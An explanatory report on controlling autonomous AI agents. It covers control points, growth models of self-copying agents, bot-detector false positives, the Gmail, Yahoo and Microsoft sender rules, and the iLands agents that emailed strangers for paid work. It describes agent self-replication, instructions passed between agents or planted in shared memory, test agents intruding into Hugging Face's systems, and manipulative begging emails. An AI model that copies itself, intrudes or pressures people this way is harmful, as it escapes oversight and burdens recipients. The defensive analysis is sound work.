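# Detecting and containing autonomous AI agents that spread across social networks and email

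## How agents spread online and who can stop them

An autonomous agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions online without a person approving each one. The model only produces text. The surrounding program stores the passwords, sends the email or fills in the registration form, and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. An operator is the person or company that starts the agent, pays for it and can stop it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can download and run, introduced such programs to a wide public in early 2026. Social networks, mail services and web hosts now have to decide which agents to allow and how to block the rest.

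Researchers define the term slightly differently. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email and files, applies it to systems that plan and act towards a goal over many steps. It places its own agents at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5 because they can send email or manage files unaided but do not reliably recognise when a task exceeds their competence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, requires a system to do most tasks independently but allows it to rely on a person for critical decisions.

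The split between model and program matters more for stopping an agent than its exact level of autonomy. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the program is conventional software. Revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection will halt it, whatever text the model produces.

### Three meanings of "spreading"

People say that agents "spread" when one operator starts a large group of them, called a fleet. The company iLands runs a fleet whose agents email strangers and beg for money, as Koebler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*. According to Axios' *The autonomous world is arriving. No one is ready*, 1.5 million agents joined Moltbook, a social network for agents, within days, and security researchers found only 17,000 people behind them, or about 88 agents each. Agents in a fleet don't multiply by themselves, so the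 useful controls apply to the operator: a limit on accounts per person, a charge for each account, and closure of the account that pays for all of them.

"Spread" also covers a message that makes other people's agents pass it on. An agent reads text from strangers and may treat it as an instruction, so a single post can travel from agent to agent without increasing the number of agents. Suspending the accounts involved would punish operators who are victims. Deleting the message and restricting what an agent may do with text that did not come from its operator both help, but neither is a complete defense because instructions can reach agents in other ways. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes three routes: instructions can pass between agents, arrive inside a common software release, or be planted later in shared memory.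 Scanning releases does not address the first or third route.

Self-replication, the narrowest sense of spreading, means that an agent installs a working copy of itself on another machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a strict test: the agent must copy the model's own files, the application code and the software environment without human supervision. The essay *Personality self-replicators* describes a lighter form. An OpenClaw agent differs from any other mainly in a few text files of about 50 kilobytes, which it can copy to a rented server while still buying the model's answers from a company. That is far easier than moving a model file of perhaps a terabyte, but the copy then depends on a supplier that can refuse to serve it. Full self-replication remains confined to experiments. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports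 that the UK AI Security Institute saw measured capability rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts. Controls have to find and remove copies, or make new ones harder to install, faster than the copies multiply.

### What an agent needs

An agent needs access to a model, a machine to run on, an account or address to reach people with, and money to pay for the rest. Each need creates a control point, meaning a service that the agent depends on and that a company or volunteer can refuse to provide.

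| Need | Who can withdraw it | Where that power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | The model provider, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access | The operator can switch providers, or use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and no provider can switch off |
| A machine | The web host or cloud company | The host has to notice first, and an agent looks much like any other small web application |
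| An account or address | The registration page, the mail server, the platform's moderators | The refusal closes one channel, and the agent keeps running |
| Money | Card companies and payment services | Some hosting is free, and cryptocurrency is harder to cut off than a card |

The right-hand column shows why so few stops are final. Perez argues that the developer, deployer and infrastructure company can each halt part of an agentic system, but none of them can halt all of it. An incident in July 2026 supports his argument. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion, but it could not contact the agents' operator because it did not know who that was. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

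Perez analysed 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that someone had stopped the AI in 241 of them. In 34 of those, it was an infrastructure supplier. That figure is a weak guide to how well such interventions work, because only about a tenth of the incidents involved agents, and a database of harms seldom includes cases where an intervention prevented the harm.

Some of the simplest barriers are among the most effective at stopping agents. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published a letter from an agent that had a rented server and 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. By its own account, the agent never reached an identity check in twenty hours, because sign-up puzzles (CAPTCHAs), blocks on data-centre addresses, minimum account ages and slow payouts stopped it first. This is one agent's report, and its rules forbade it to forge documents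 or defeat identity checks. An operator without those rules might have met the obstacles in a different order.

The common controls work at different stages. Account checks come before the agent has done anything. The service asks for a phone number, a payment card, a solved puzzle or a liveness check (a test, usually by camera, that a living person is present). These checks add work or expense to every account, which hinders an operator who wants ten thousand accounts far more than one who wants a single account, but they also place the same burden on every person who signs up.

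A rate limit caps how many actions an account, address or domain can take in a given time. Its big advantage is that the service does not need to know who is an agent. But an operator with a hundred accounts gets a hundred times the allowance, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the service screens accounts. The limit also restricts people who post or send many messages for legitimate reasons.

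Blocklists are lists of addresses, domains or accounts that have already been used for abuse. A server that checks a blocklist refuses anything on it, which protects the server from abusers that others have already encountered. An entry is added only after someone has been harmed, and blocking an address also blocks any innocent users who share it.

Model providers and hosts can stop agents most widely, because when one closes an operator's account, every agent that runs on it stops at once on all platforms. The effect lasts until the operator buys the same service elsewhere.

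### When copies outgrow their losses

Researchers have long modelled malicious software as an epidemic with a reproduction number, as *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) notes, and the same arithmetic fits an agent that copies itself. The reproduction number R is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before it stops working:

R = attempts per day × chance of success × days of life

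Suppose a copy tries to install itself elsewhere 20 times a day, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and the copy runs for 10 days before someone removes it or its money runs out. Each copy then makes an average of R = 20 × 0.01 × 10 = 2 new copies, and the tenth generation has 1,024 members for every copy at the start. Halving R would hold the population steady, so controls have to cut it by more than half to make the population shrink. A limit of 9 attempts a day is enough, since 9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.9.

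Several controls together can bring R below 1. With 15 attempts a day, a success rate of 0.8% and a life of 8 days, R is 0.96, although none of the three factors has fallen by more than a quarter. Reducing R further limits the total number of copies. At R = 0.9, one original copy leads on average to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 copies, including itself, before the line dies out, compared with two at R = 0.5.

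Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, write the same condition as a balance of additions and losses. In each interval of length τ, every one of N agents makes an attempt that succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ agents on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members to spent budgets, lost access, detection or shutdown:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows only if q exceeds μ/κ. In the example above, a copy makes 200 attempts in its life, so μ is 1/200. Each success adds one copy, so κ is 1 and q must exceed 0.5%, which is half of the assumed 1%. Crawley and Tanaka count an agent only once it is running and can help to add others, so a copied file alone does not count. They count a controlling agent and its internal helpers as one agent.

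In this version, whether the population grows does not depend on its size. That changes if agents work together, because a larger group may find ways in that a smaller one misses. Crawley and Tanaka let the chance of success rise with the number of agents and find a threshold size above which the population grows. In their example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to maintain its size, so it shrinks, while a group of more than about 463 of the same agents grows. They invented the numbers and call the model a toy, and it does not show that any existing population is near the threshold. It does give a reason to act while the population is small and to distrust an R measured on only a few agents.

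Measuring one service at a time can also mislead. Matsuoka gives an example, again with made-up values, of two groups of agents that can compromise each other. A compromised agent in the first group produces 0.75 new cases in its own group and 0.40 in the other, while one in the second group produces 0.45 in its own group and 0.55 in the other. Each group looks safe on its own because its internal growth factor is below 1, but the combined growth factor (the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two table) is 1.092. Isolating messages and removing compromised agents sooner lowers it to 0.381.

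A fleet grows only when its operator starts new agents, because the existing ones don't create more. Matsuoka likewise treats a common release or broadcast as a push from outside the system. An operator who starts 1,000 agents a day, each lasting 10 days, keeps 10,000 running even though R is zero. If platforms find them twice as fast, the fleet falls to 5,000, but the operator can restore it by starting 2,000 a day. There is no threshold below which the fleet dies out. Its size depends on the operator's budget and the cost of each replacement, so a control has to raise that cost or reach the operator directly.

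### Why detectors accuse so many people

Removing agents usually requires telling them apart from people, and agents may be rare. Suppose 1% of the accounts on a platform with 100 million accounts are agents, a share called the base rate. A detector that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the humans would flag 950,000 agents and 990,000 humans. About 51% of its flags would be false positives, meaning people or permitted accounts that the platform mistakes for forbidden agents.

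Catching more agents hardly improves the share of flags that are correct, which would rise only to 50% even if the detector found every agent. Cutting the false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of humans would raise that share to 91%. In 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer break-ins, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false alarm rates of around 1%.

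Published scores tend to hide the problem. In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), a classifier that looked at account behaviour did very well, and better than one that looked at what the accounts wrote, but between 39% and 47% of the test accounts were bots. On such a sample, more than 98% of the flags from the invented detector above would be right. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how far this share falls when real cases are rare, for the related task of spotting agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time, but when attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. For this reason, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting both precision, the share of flags that are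 right, and recall, the share of real cases found.

User reports are also unreliable. In an experiment with 80 bots among 305 accounts, *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) found that 47% of the accounts with a single report were bots, and that 38 of the bots were never reported. Outside the laboratory, users suspect ordinary people. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) examined the query logs of Botometer, a public tool for detecting bots on Twitter, and found that users mostly checked established, political, English-language accounts.

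The harm from a false positive depends on what follows the flag. Having to solve a puzzle would annoy the 990,000 people wrongly flagged, but losing their accounts would do them real damage. A second check can reduce the number of people wrongly flagged. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, only 9,900 humans would fail both checks, along with 902,500 agents. In practice, errors are rarely unrelated, because an unusual person tends to look unusual to every test.

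### Measuring what a control achieves

Comparing controls on services as different as a mail system and an encyclopedia requires measuring the same things for each control: what it stopped, for how long, what burdens it imposed, and on whom.

The number of blocked accounts is a poor measure of what was stopped unless someone also knows how many accounts got through and how many operators ran the blocked ones. How long the disruption lasts needs to be measured separately, because operators come back. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized the servers of the Emotet malware and made arrests, but *Personality self-replicators* notes that it was spreading again within a year.

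Controls can block legitimate accounts, cause delays, and use up staff time and money, and these burdens often fall on someone other than the party that chose the control. A sign-up puzzle takes little effort for the platform to run but adds a minute for every new user. Reviewing each application by hand shifts the work to moderators, who are unpaid on many small servers. Controls can also turn away agents that a service would be willing to admit. The agent that wrote to Schneier declared itself an AI at the top of every post, but reported that it met the same refusals as programs that declared nothing.

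## Gmail and Yahoo's rules for bulk email senders

A social network can block an agent at registration, but a mail provider often can't, because anyone with a mail server can write to a Gmail address without a Google account. The receiving server has to assess each message as it arrives, and it relies heavily on the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to prove which domain their mail comes from, keep complaints low and let people unsubscribe with one click. The companies had marketers and spammers in mind, but the rules also cover mail from AI agents.

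### How a receiving server judges a message

An email carries two sender addresses. The reader sees the "From" address, and the sending server also supplies a return address for notices of failed delivery. For most of email's history, a sender could put almost anything in either. Sender authentication, which is technical proof that an email comes from the domain it names, now makes false addresses harder to use.

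The receiving server usually starts with SPF (Sender Policy Framework). A domain's owner uses the DNS, the public directory in which computers look up domains, to publish a list of the servers that may send the domain's mail. The receiving server finds the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether the connecting machine is on it.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the message using a secret key, and the receiving server checks the signature against a public key that the signing domain publishes. A valid signature shows that the domain took responsibility for the message and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way.

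A fraudster can pass both checks with a domain of his own and still put a bank's address in the "From" line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) deals with that trick. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current standard, give the receiving server this procedure:

1. Take the domain from the "From" address and look for a DMARC record in the DNS. If there is none, DMARC does not apply.
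2. Collect the domains that SPF and DKIM have confirmed.
3. Compare them with the "From" domain. Normally they need only belong to the same organisation, so news.example.com matches example.com. One match is enough for a pass.
4. If nothing matches, consult the preference in the DMARC record. The owner can choose "none" (no preference), "quarantine" (treat the message as suspicious) or "reject".

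The receiver makes the final decision. Herr and Levine forbid it to reject a message solely because the owner chose "reject", since legitimate mail sometimes fails the test. They also allow the receiver to refuse a message that passes.

When a message passes authentication, the receiving server can connect it to the domain's reputation. Cloudflare's *FAQ* for its email service defines reputation as how much mailbox providers trust a sender to send good mail, and lists what affects it: authentication, undeliverable messages, complaints, volume patterns and whether recipients engage with the mail. A new domain has no history, so Google's *Email sender guidelines* advise senders to start with a low volume and increase it slowly. The guidelines warn that suddenly doubling the volume can lead to a rate limit or a loss of reputation.

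Filters also examine the content. Wen (2024) reported in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a language model Google had trained on phishing, malware and spam blocked 20% more spam than before. The receiving server may then deliver the message to the inbox, put it in the spam folder, ask the sending server to try again later, or refuse it.

### What the providers require

Google requires even a person who sends ten messages a day from their own server to use SPF or DKIM, encrypt the connection, have DNS records that correctly identify the sending machine, and keep spam complaints low. Bulk senders have to meet additional requirements. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for Outlook.com in 2025.

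| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | February 2024 | February 2024 | 5 May 2025 |
| Bulk sender | About 5,000 messages in 24 hours to personal Gmail accounts | No published number | More than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts |
| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Spam complaints | Below 0.3%, preferably below 0.1% | Below 0.3% | No stated ceiling |
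| Unsubscribing | One click for marketing mail, honoured within 48 hours | One click for marketing mail, honoured within 2 days | A method that is easy to find and use |

Google adds up all mail from the same primary domain, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, so 2,500 messages from a company's main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain make 5,000. A domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. Egressif's *Sender Requirements* notes that Yahoo has declined to publish a threshold. Yahoo's product director Marcel Becker told Mailgun, an email delivery company, that any organisation that regularly sends mass mail should regard itself as a bulk sender.

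The complaint ceiling is low. If a domain sends 5,000 messages, its complaint rate reaches 0.1% when five recipients press "report spam" and 0.3% when 15 do. Yahoo divides complaints by the number of messages that reached the inbox, according to its *Sender Requirements & Recommendations*, so messages in spam folders don't lower the rate. If a sender sends 10,000 messages, Yahoo puts 6,000 of them in spam folders, and 12 people complain, the rate is 12 in 4,000, or 0.3%, rather than 0.12%.

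Google's penalties depend on which rule a sender breaks. Google may refuse bulk mail, or send it to spam, if it lacks SPF or DKIM or if the "From" domain does not match. A sender that omits the one-click unsubscribe option loses access to Google's help with delivery problems, but Google does not automatically reject its mail. A complaint rate above 0.1% makes a sender's mail less likely to reach the inbox. Above 0.3%, the sender also loses access to help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row.

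Enforcement has become stricter in stages. In April 2024, MediaPost reported that Google would start by rejecting a percentage of the mail that broke its rules and eventually block all of it. Google announced a further increase in temporary and permanent rejections from November 2025. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describe sending mail to the junk folder first and rejecting it later, but the company decided before the start date to reject it instead. According to the announcement quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*, it did so to keep senders and recipients from wondering why a message was in the junk folder. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* now explains how senders can respond to a rejection.

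The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, gave DMARC a firmer status on 20 May 2026 by moving it to its standards track, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). Google currently accepts a match between the "From" domain and either SPF or DKIM, but it expects to require both eventually.

### Less unauthenticated mail, but plenty of authenticated phishing

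*New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 75% after Google introduced a simpler rule in 2022, requiring some form of authentication. The bulk rules then reduced unauthenticated mail further. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites figures that Google released later in 2024: a 65% reduction, 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. If the first two figures describe the same mail over the same period, roughly 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived.

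Unauthenticated mail can decline because spammers give up or because senders, including spammers, set up their records properly. Google's figures don't separate the two. A good deal of the change certainly came from senders setting up records. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. Most of the email marketers among them chose the policy "none", which satisfies Google's rules but includes no instruction to stop forgeries. Valimail (2026) found that enforcement, meaning a policy stricter than "none", had levelled off at 42%.

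Phishing is a better test because no recipient wants it. BetaNews' *62 percent of phishing emails pass DMARC checks* (2024) reported that figure from data collected by the security company Darktrace. Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify* put the share at 70% for 2025, when Darktrace detected more than 32 million phishing emails. Both figures cover only what Darktrace caught among its own customers, so the increase may partly reflect a different set of customers, but authentication failed to exclude most of the phishing in both samples.

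In the third quarter of 2026, 89.3% of all email passed DMARC, according to Cloudflare data in TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). If that rate and Darktrace's 70% for phishing emails both held for the same stream of mail, learning that a message had passed would lower the chance that it was phishing by only about a fifth.

Wen reported that users saw 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. This measure is closer to what recipients care about. But Google had introduced several protections over the year, including the language model, and Wen does not say how much each contributed.

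None of these measurements is specifically about autonomous agents. DMARC could not single them out, because an agent's mail passes if it comes from a properly configured domain. Herr and Levine point out that DMARC confirms only the domain and not the part of the address before the @, so a pass cannot distinguish one mailbox at a company from another or show whether a person wrote the message. A pass also doesn't show that the recipient wants the message.

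Authentication is still useful against a fleet because it makes complaints accumulate against a domain that the operator controls. An operator who ruins one domain has to get another and build up its volume slowly. This risk deters mass mailings, such as those from the iLands fleet, much more than it deters an agent that sends thirty individually written letters a day. That agent is far below the bulk threshold, does not have to offer one-click unsubscribe, and may annoy people for weeks before enough of them report it.

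### Mailboxes for people and mailboxes for agents

The company that provides the sender's mailbox can intervene earlier, by asking for a phone number at sign-up and limiting how much a new account sends. AgentMail, which sells mailboxes for AI agents, gave such obstacles as its reason for existing. In its launch post, it complained that providers such as Gmail offer no way for software to create new inboxes, charge a monthly fee for each one and impose restrictive sending limits. These restrictions also make it harder to start a fleet of agents.

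AgentMail removes most of them. In its guide for developers, it says a program can create an address with one request, with "no verification, no human in the loop". But AgentMail's *What are the rate limits?* lists limits of 100 emails a day on the free plan, 1,000 on the next and 15,000 on the one above, with larger customers negotiating their own. The strictest limit applies to an agent that signs itself up. It gets one inbox and can send ten emails a day, only to the person it named at registration, until that person verifies the account and it moves to the free plan.

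Competitors use other restrictions. Nylas allows 20 messages per account per day on its free plan and sets no default daily cap on paid plans, though customers can add their own. InboxAPI's *Email for AI Agents* describes a weekly cap on recipients and a proof-of-work test at sign-up, in which the applicant's computer must complete a calculation. The test requires no human effort and, like other sign-up checks, mainly hinders operators who want many accounts.

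Under its *Acceptable Use Policy*, MultiMail also reviews an account when more than 2% of its messages bounce or more than 0.1% draw complaints, and restricts accounts whose bounces exceed 5%. If a recipient asks an agent to stop, in whatever words, the agent must stop writing to them. This requirement applies even to personal emails with no unsubscribe button, which Google's one-click rule does not cover.

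Mailbox services such as AgentMail have a commercial reason to enforce their rules, even against agents that send very little, because their customers share a reputation. AgentMail's free inboxes use its own domain. Fifty free accounts that each sent 100 messages a day to Gmail users would together reach Google's bulk threshold, and complaints about any one of them would count against that shared domain.

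However, the same companies earn money from email volume. AgentMail advertises "cold outreach", meaning messages to people the sender has had no contact with, while Google advises against writing to anyone who has not signed up. AgentMail also recommends that customers who send a lot of mail divide it among several inboxes. This can ease limits on a single address, but Google still counts the mail together if the inboxes are on one domain. It is harder to establish how often any of these companies suspends an agent's account than what its rules permit.

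### Lost mail and dependence on a few companies

Small senders' mail can be disrupted by what other senders do. Many use a delivery company that sends mail for several customers from one IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Google warns that any of those customers can damage the reputation of all the others, and that when the address reaches its sending quota, every domain using it has to stop sending. A marketing campaign by one customer can therefore prevent a small charity from sending mail for a day.

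Other senders fail because they don't know the rules. In Mailgun's survey, 36.9% of senders were unaware of the Google and Yahoo requirements, though some of them probably sent too little for the bulk rules to apply. MarTech, a trade publication for marketers, predicted that legitimate companies would spend more on staff and software to comply. Providers also make mistakes. Microsoft has acknowledged a problem that might cause it to temporarily reject mail from certain IP addresses at higher rates. Google has published a count of the unauthenticated messages that disappeared, but no estimate of how many of them recipients had wanted.

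Legitimate messages sent through mailing lists can fail DMARC. When a member writes to a list, the list's server forwards the message to the other members, but the member's domain has not authorised that server under SPF. If the list also changes the text, such as by adding a footer, it can break the DKIM signature. The message then fails DMARC, and a subscriber's provider may reject it. List software may treat repeated rejections as a sign that the subscriber's address no longer works and remove it. Herr and Levine tell receivers to look for other evidence before rejecting such mail, but concede that few do. Most lists now replace the author's address in the "From" line with one of their own. Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from its matching rule.

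The broader objection is that a few companies decide whose mail arrives. Gmail alone had more than 2.5 billion users in 2024, according to Wen. *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020) found that about 24% of the domains it examined directed at least some of their incoming mail to Google or Microsoft. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) suggests that large providers may add to this concentration when they quietly block IP addresses in the name of fighting spam. A person whose own server keeps getting blocked has a good reason to move to Gmail, though the paper does not measure this effect.

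Kumaran defends the requirements as "basic email hygiene", and says that many senders already met most of them and that Google built them on open standards that benefit every email user. This is a fair answer for authentication, because any mail server can read the same SPF, DKIM and DMARC records, and a small provider gains as much from them as Google does. It is less convincing for reputation and complaints, which each company measures among its own users and judges by its own formula. Google does not accept requests from email providers to join a list of approved senders, and it helps with delivery problems only if a bulk sender already meets all its requirements.

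## iLands: thousands of agents emailing strangers for paid work

iLands is an app in which people create AI agents that have to earn money for their own computing. In August and September 2026, these agents emailed journalists, academics and company founders they had no connection with, usually to offer a small job for about $20. Some people received dozens of these emails, although no single agent had to send many. The case therefore tests controls that count messages per sender.

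### Why the agents needed money

Kaixin Tang's start-up PawLogic launched iLands in late July 2026 after a three-week trial. Its press release, *iLands launches* (2026), describes agents that keep their memories, earnings and relationships from one day to the next, can accept or refuse work, and can hire each other. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* reports, based on the company's documentation, that agents can have their own email addresses, research the public web and contact people, if their settings permit it. A user creates the agent and may give it a task, but PawLogic runs nearly all the agents on its own service, so the user and the company share the operator's role.

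An agent spends tokens whenever it thinks, writes or uses tools. These tokens are iLands' own currency, not the units of text that AI companies call tokens. Tang wrote on X that about 1,000 tokens represent $1 of computing, that a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000, and that the average agent spends about 230 a day. More than 27,000 agents existed when he wrote.

At those prices, an average agent costs $0.23 a day. Its starting balance lasts 13 to 43 days, and one $20 job pays for about 87 more days if the agent receives the full amount.

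An agent whose balance reaches zero enters what Tang calls "Deep Rest". It stops running but keeps its history and possessions, and it can recover. Only 173 agents, about 0.6% of the total, were in that state. The emails sounded more desperate. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Yun, an agent whose profile picture looked like a child. Yun had received no orders in 26 days and said its token budget "makes looking for work a survival mechanic for me".

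Tang also wrote that PawLogic was covering much of the computing cost. The total cost for 27,000 agents is about $6,200 a day. Agents that sell nothing should eventually run out of money and stop, but the company's subsidy delays that.

### Who received the emails

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness and welfare, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails in a week, starting on 9 September. Nearly all began by mentioning his research. Some contained only questions, but most were requests for a donation or paid work.

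Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, received over a dozen such emails in three days, according to Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026). The agents offered to do his research for about $25, and one opened by correcting a poem on his website's error page. The count is approximate, since the article's introduction gives it as half a dozen in two days. favour_ilands (2026) pointed out this discrepancy in *I checked the “AI agents are spamming inboxes” story at the source*. favour_ilands is itself an iLands agent, but readers can check the discrepancy in Smith's article.

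Tangermann reported on 15 September that Futurism's staff had counted more than a dozen emails in six weeks, so the mailings had probably begun by early August. Software founders also received them after posting on the discussion site Hacker News. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, Jay reproduces an email from an agent called Razzlo, which had found his comment in a thread of more than a thousand. The email listed his product's competitors and offered a research report within 48 hours for $20.

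All these counts come from people who received enough emails to write or talk about them. They show that the fleet could overwhelm an individual, but not how many emails it sent in total. Kgomo notes that measuring the total would require delivery records.

One agent's public log helps show how it chose recipients. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) follows an agent called Valdris, whose user went by Maltrix. On 11 September, Valdris emailed Rascal News, a site about tabletop games, to advertise a five-page adventure priced at 2,500 tokens, or $2.50. The next day it checked the guidelines of another site, EN World, found that they excluded AI-generated work, and sent nothing. On 15 September it looked up contact details for three more outlets. A Rascal staff member replied on 16 September without realising that Valdris was an AI, and Valdris recorded that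 Rascal had said no.

A published policy against AI work therefore had some effect. Yun also reported skipping an outlet because of its policy. But a policy protects only those who have published one, and only from agents that look for it and comply.

### Why so cheap an email is worth sending

Nobody has published the cost of one iLands email. Suppose finding a recipient and writing to them costs 2.3 cents, a tenth of an agent's average daily spending. An agent making $20 per sale would then break even with one buyer for about every 870 emails. A person who spent ten minutes on each email and valued their time at $20 an hour would need one buyer for every six.

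Jay makes the same point from the recipient's side. Writing a personalised sales email used to take a few minutes, which limited how many a person could send. Agents have removed that limit, but reading the emails still takes time. If each of the 869 people who bought nothing spent half a minute on the message, they would together lose more than seven hours for one $20 sale. Kgomo adds that a well-researched pitch may take more attention than an obviously irrelevant one, because the reader has to consider whether it is right.

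The agents also have a financial incentive to send more email. An agent that sends one email a week has to sell a $20 job to one in 12 recipients to cover its running costs. If it sends one a day, it has to sell to only one in 87, although the extra emails would raise its costs somewhat.

Sales seem to have been rare. According to the subject line of one email Koebler received, agents were selling and almost nobody was buying. In October, iLands advertised a few successes on its home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, including $25 for a history of a railway tunnel and a $105 contract to improve a business's local visibility. It had more than 77,000 active agents by then, so a few sales are little evidence of the average agent's prospects.

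### Why a limit on each agent fails

An example policy in Nylas' *agent email policies* caps each agent's mailbox at 200 emails a day, which would let 27,000 agents send 5.4 million a day. If PawLogic instead allowed each agent only one email a week, a hypothetical limit that would be very strict for a business mailbox, the fleet would still send 27,000 a week, or about 3,860 a day. Even if every recipient used Gmail, that would be below the roughly 5,000 a day at which Google's rules for bulk senders start to apply.

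Sebo could still receive 40 emails in a week under this limit. It would take only one agent in 675 to choose him.

If the agents picked recipients at random from a million people, each person would receive an email about once every 37 weeks. But agents looking for customers search the same public web, so they can end up choosing the same people without anyone coordinating them. For example, an agent looking for someone who might care about an AI's lack of money will easily find a researcher on AI welfare.

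The problem also grows with the number of agents. iLands listed 77,508 active agents on 23 October. If each sent one email a week, they would send about 11,070 a day in total, and a person emailed by one in every 675 agents would receive about 115 a week.

A limit on each recipient would work better. Before sending an email, PawLogic's software would check the address against a record shared by the whole fleet and refuse to send if any agent had written to it in, say, the previous month. Sebo would have received one email instead of 40. However, a useless offer from one agent could block a useful offer from another. Nylas likewise advises customers to combine a cap with rules about whom an agent may email, because a cap limits only how many emails the agent sends.

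### What PawLogic changed

Tang apologised to Sebo on X and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". PawLogic had added a way to unsubscribe and was still reviewing rate limits, the removal of duplicate approaches by different agents, and controls to stop further contact. Koebler confirmed that new emails contained a link to unsubscribe from all iLands mail.

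Tang gave a similar answer to Cameron Berg, an AI alignment researcher who had called an email from one of the agents manipulative. According to Tangermann, Tang replied that neither iLands nor any person had specified whom to email or how to frame the request.

That may well be true, but PawLogic still bears a good deal of responsibility. It gave the agents a budget that runs down, a way to email strangers and a reason to seek outside income, so it did not need to tell 40 of them to write to Sebo. The company also stood to gain more than fees, since it planned to train future models on records of the agents' activities and regarded payment by real customers as a valuable signal.

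The unsubscribe link helps people only after they have received an email. Removing duplicates would help them before that, and a shared list of refusals would apply one person's refusal to every agent. Valdris recorded Rascal's refusal in its own memory, which would not by itself stop the next agent from writing to Rascal.

PawLogic had already shown that it could impose limits across the platform when it capped the tokens agents could transfer each day during the trial. According to PawLogic, a group called Sanctuary, whose members pooled tokens to rescue agents that were running out, then began recording IOUs and settling them later. A cap on email could also have unexpected effects, such as moving sales pitches to other channels.

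The emails continued after the link appeared. Dan Hon, who writes the newsletter Things That Caught My Attention, received one on 16 September from an agent that was 18 days old and had sold nothing (*Dan, stop encouraging it*, 2026). There are no press reports of any mail provider or web host acting against iLands, and neither PawLogic nor the mail providers have published figures showing whether the volume later fell.

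Some agents looked for customers in less intrusive ways. favour_ilands published its October article on a site for programmers and invited readers to send it claims to check. A songwriting agent called Rob set up a public shop instead of writing to strangers. Others had moved onto social media, and iLands counted 5,210 agents that had acted on X by late October. But the company still presented unsolicited email as a route to success. Its home page celebrated one agent whose email to the philosopher Henry Shevlin had led to a paid commission, and another that had written to the philosopher Toby Ord.

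### One domain to block

Smith's and Hon's emails all came from the domain ilands.app, with the agent's name before the @. A recipient could block every agent with one filter on that domain, regardless of what the emails offered or how many agents PawLogic added. A mail provider could do the same for all its users. The risk of blocking wanted mail was small, since the people most likely to miss it were those who had hired an agent.

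Other senders spread their mail across more domains. *Agentic AI in Lead Generation*, by the email security company Mimecast, lists 442 domains in its data on sales mail linked to a tool called GoZen. If a fleet divided 3,860 emails a day evenly among that many domains, each domain would send fewer than nine a day. Recipients would have to block hundreds of domains, and each one would attract very few complaints.

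Agents with ordinary mailboxes would be even harder to block. No provider can refuse all mail from gmail.com just because some of its users are agents. Nylas' *agent accounts* describes mailboxes for agents that recipients cannot distinguish from a person's. A recipient would have to block each address separately. Only the company that supplied the mailboxes could see that they belonged to the same customer, so it would become the most useful control point.

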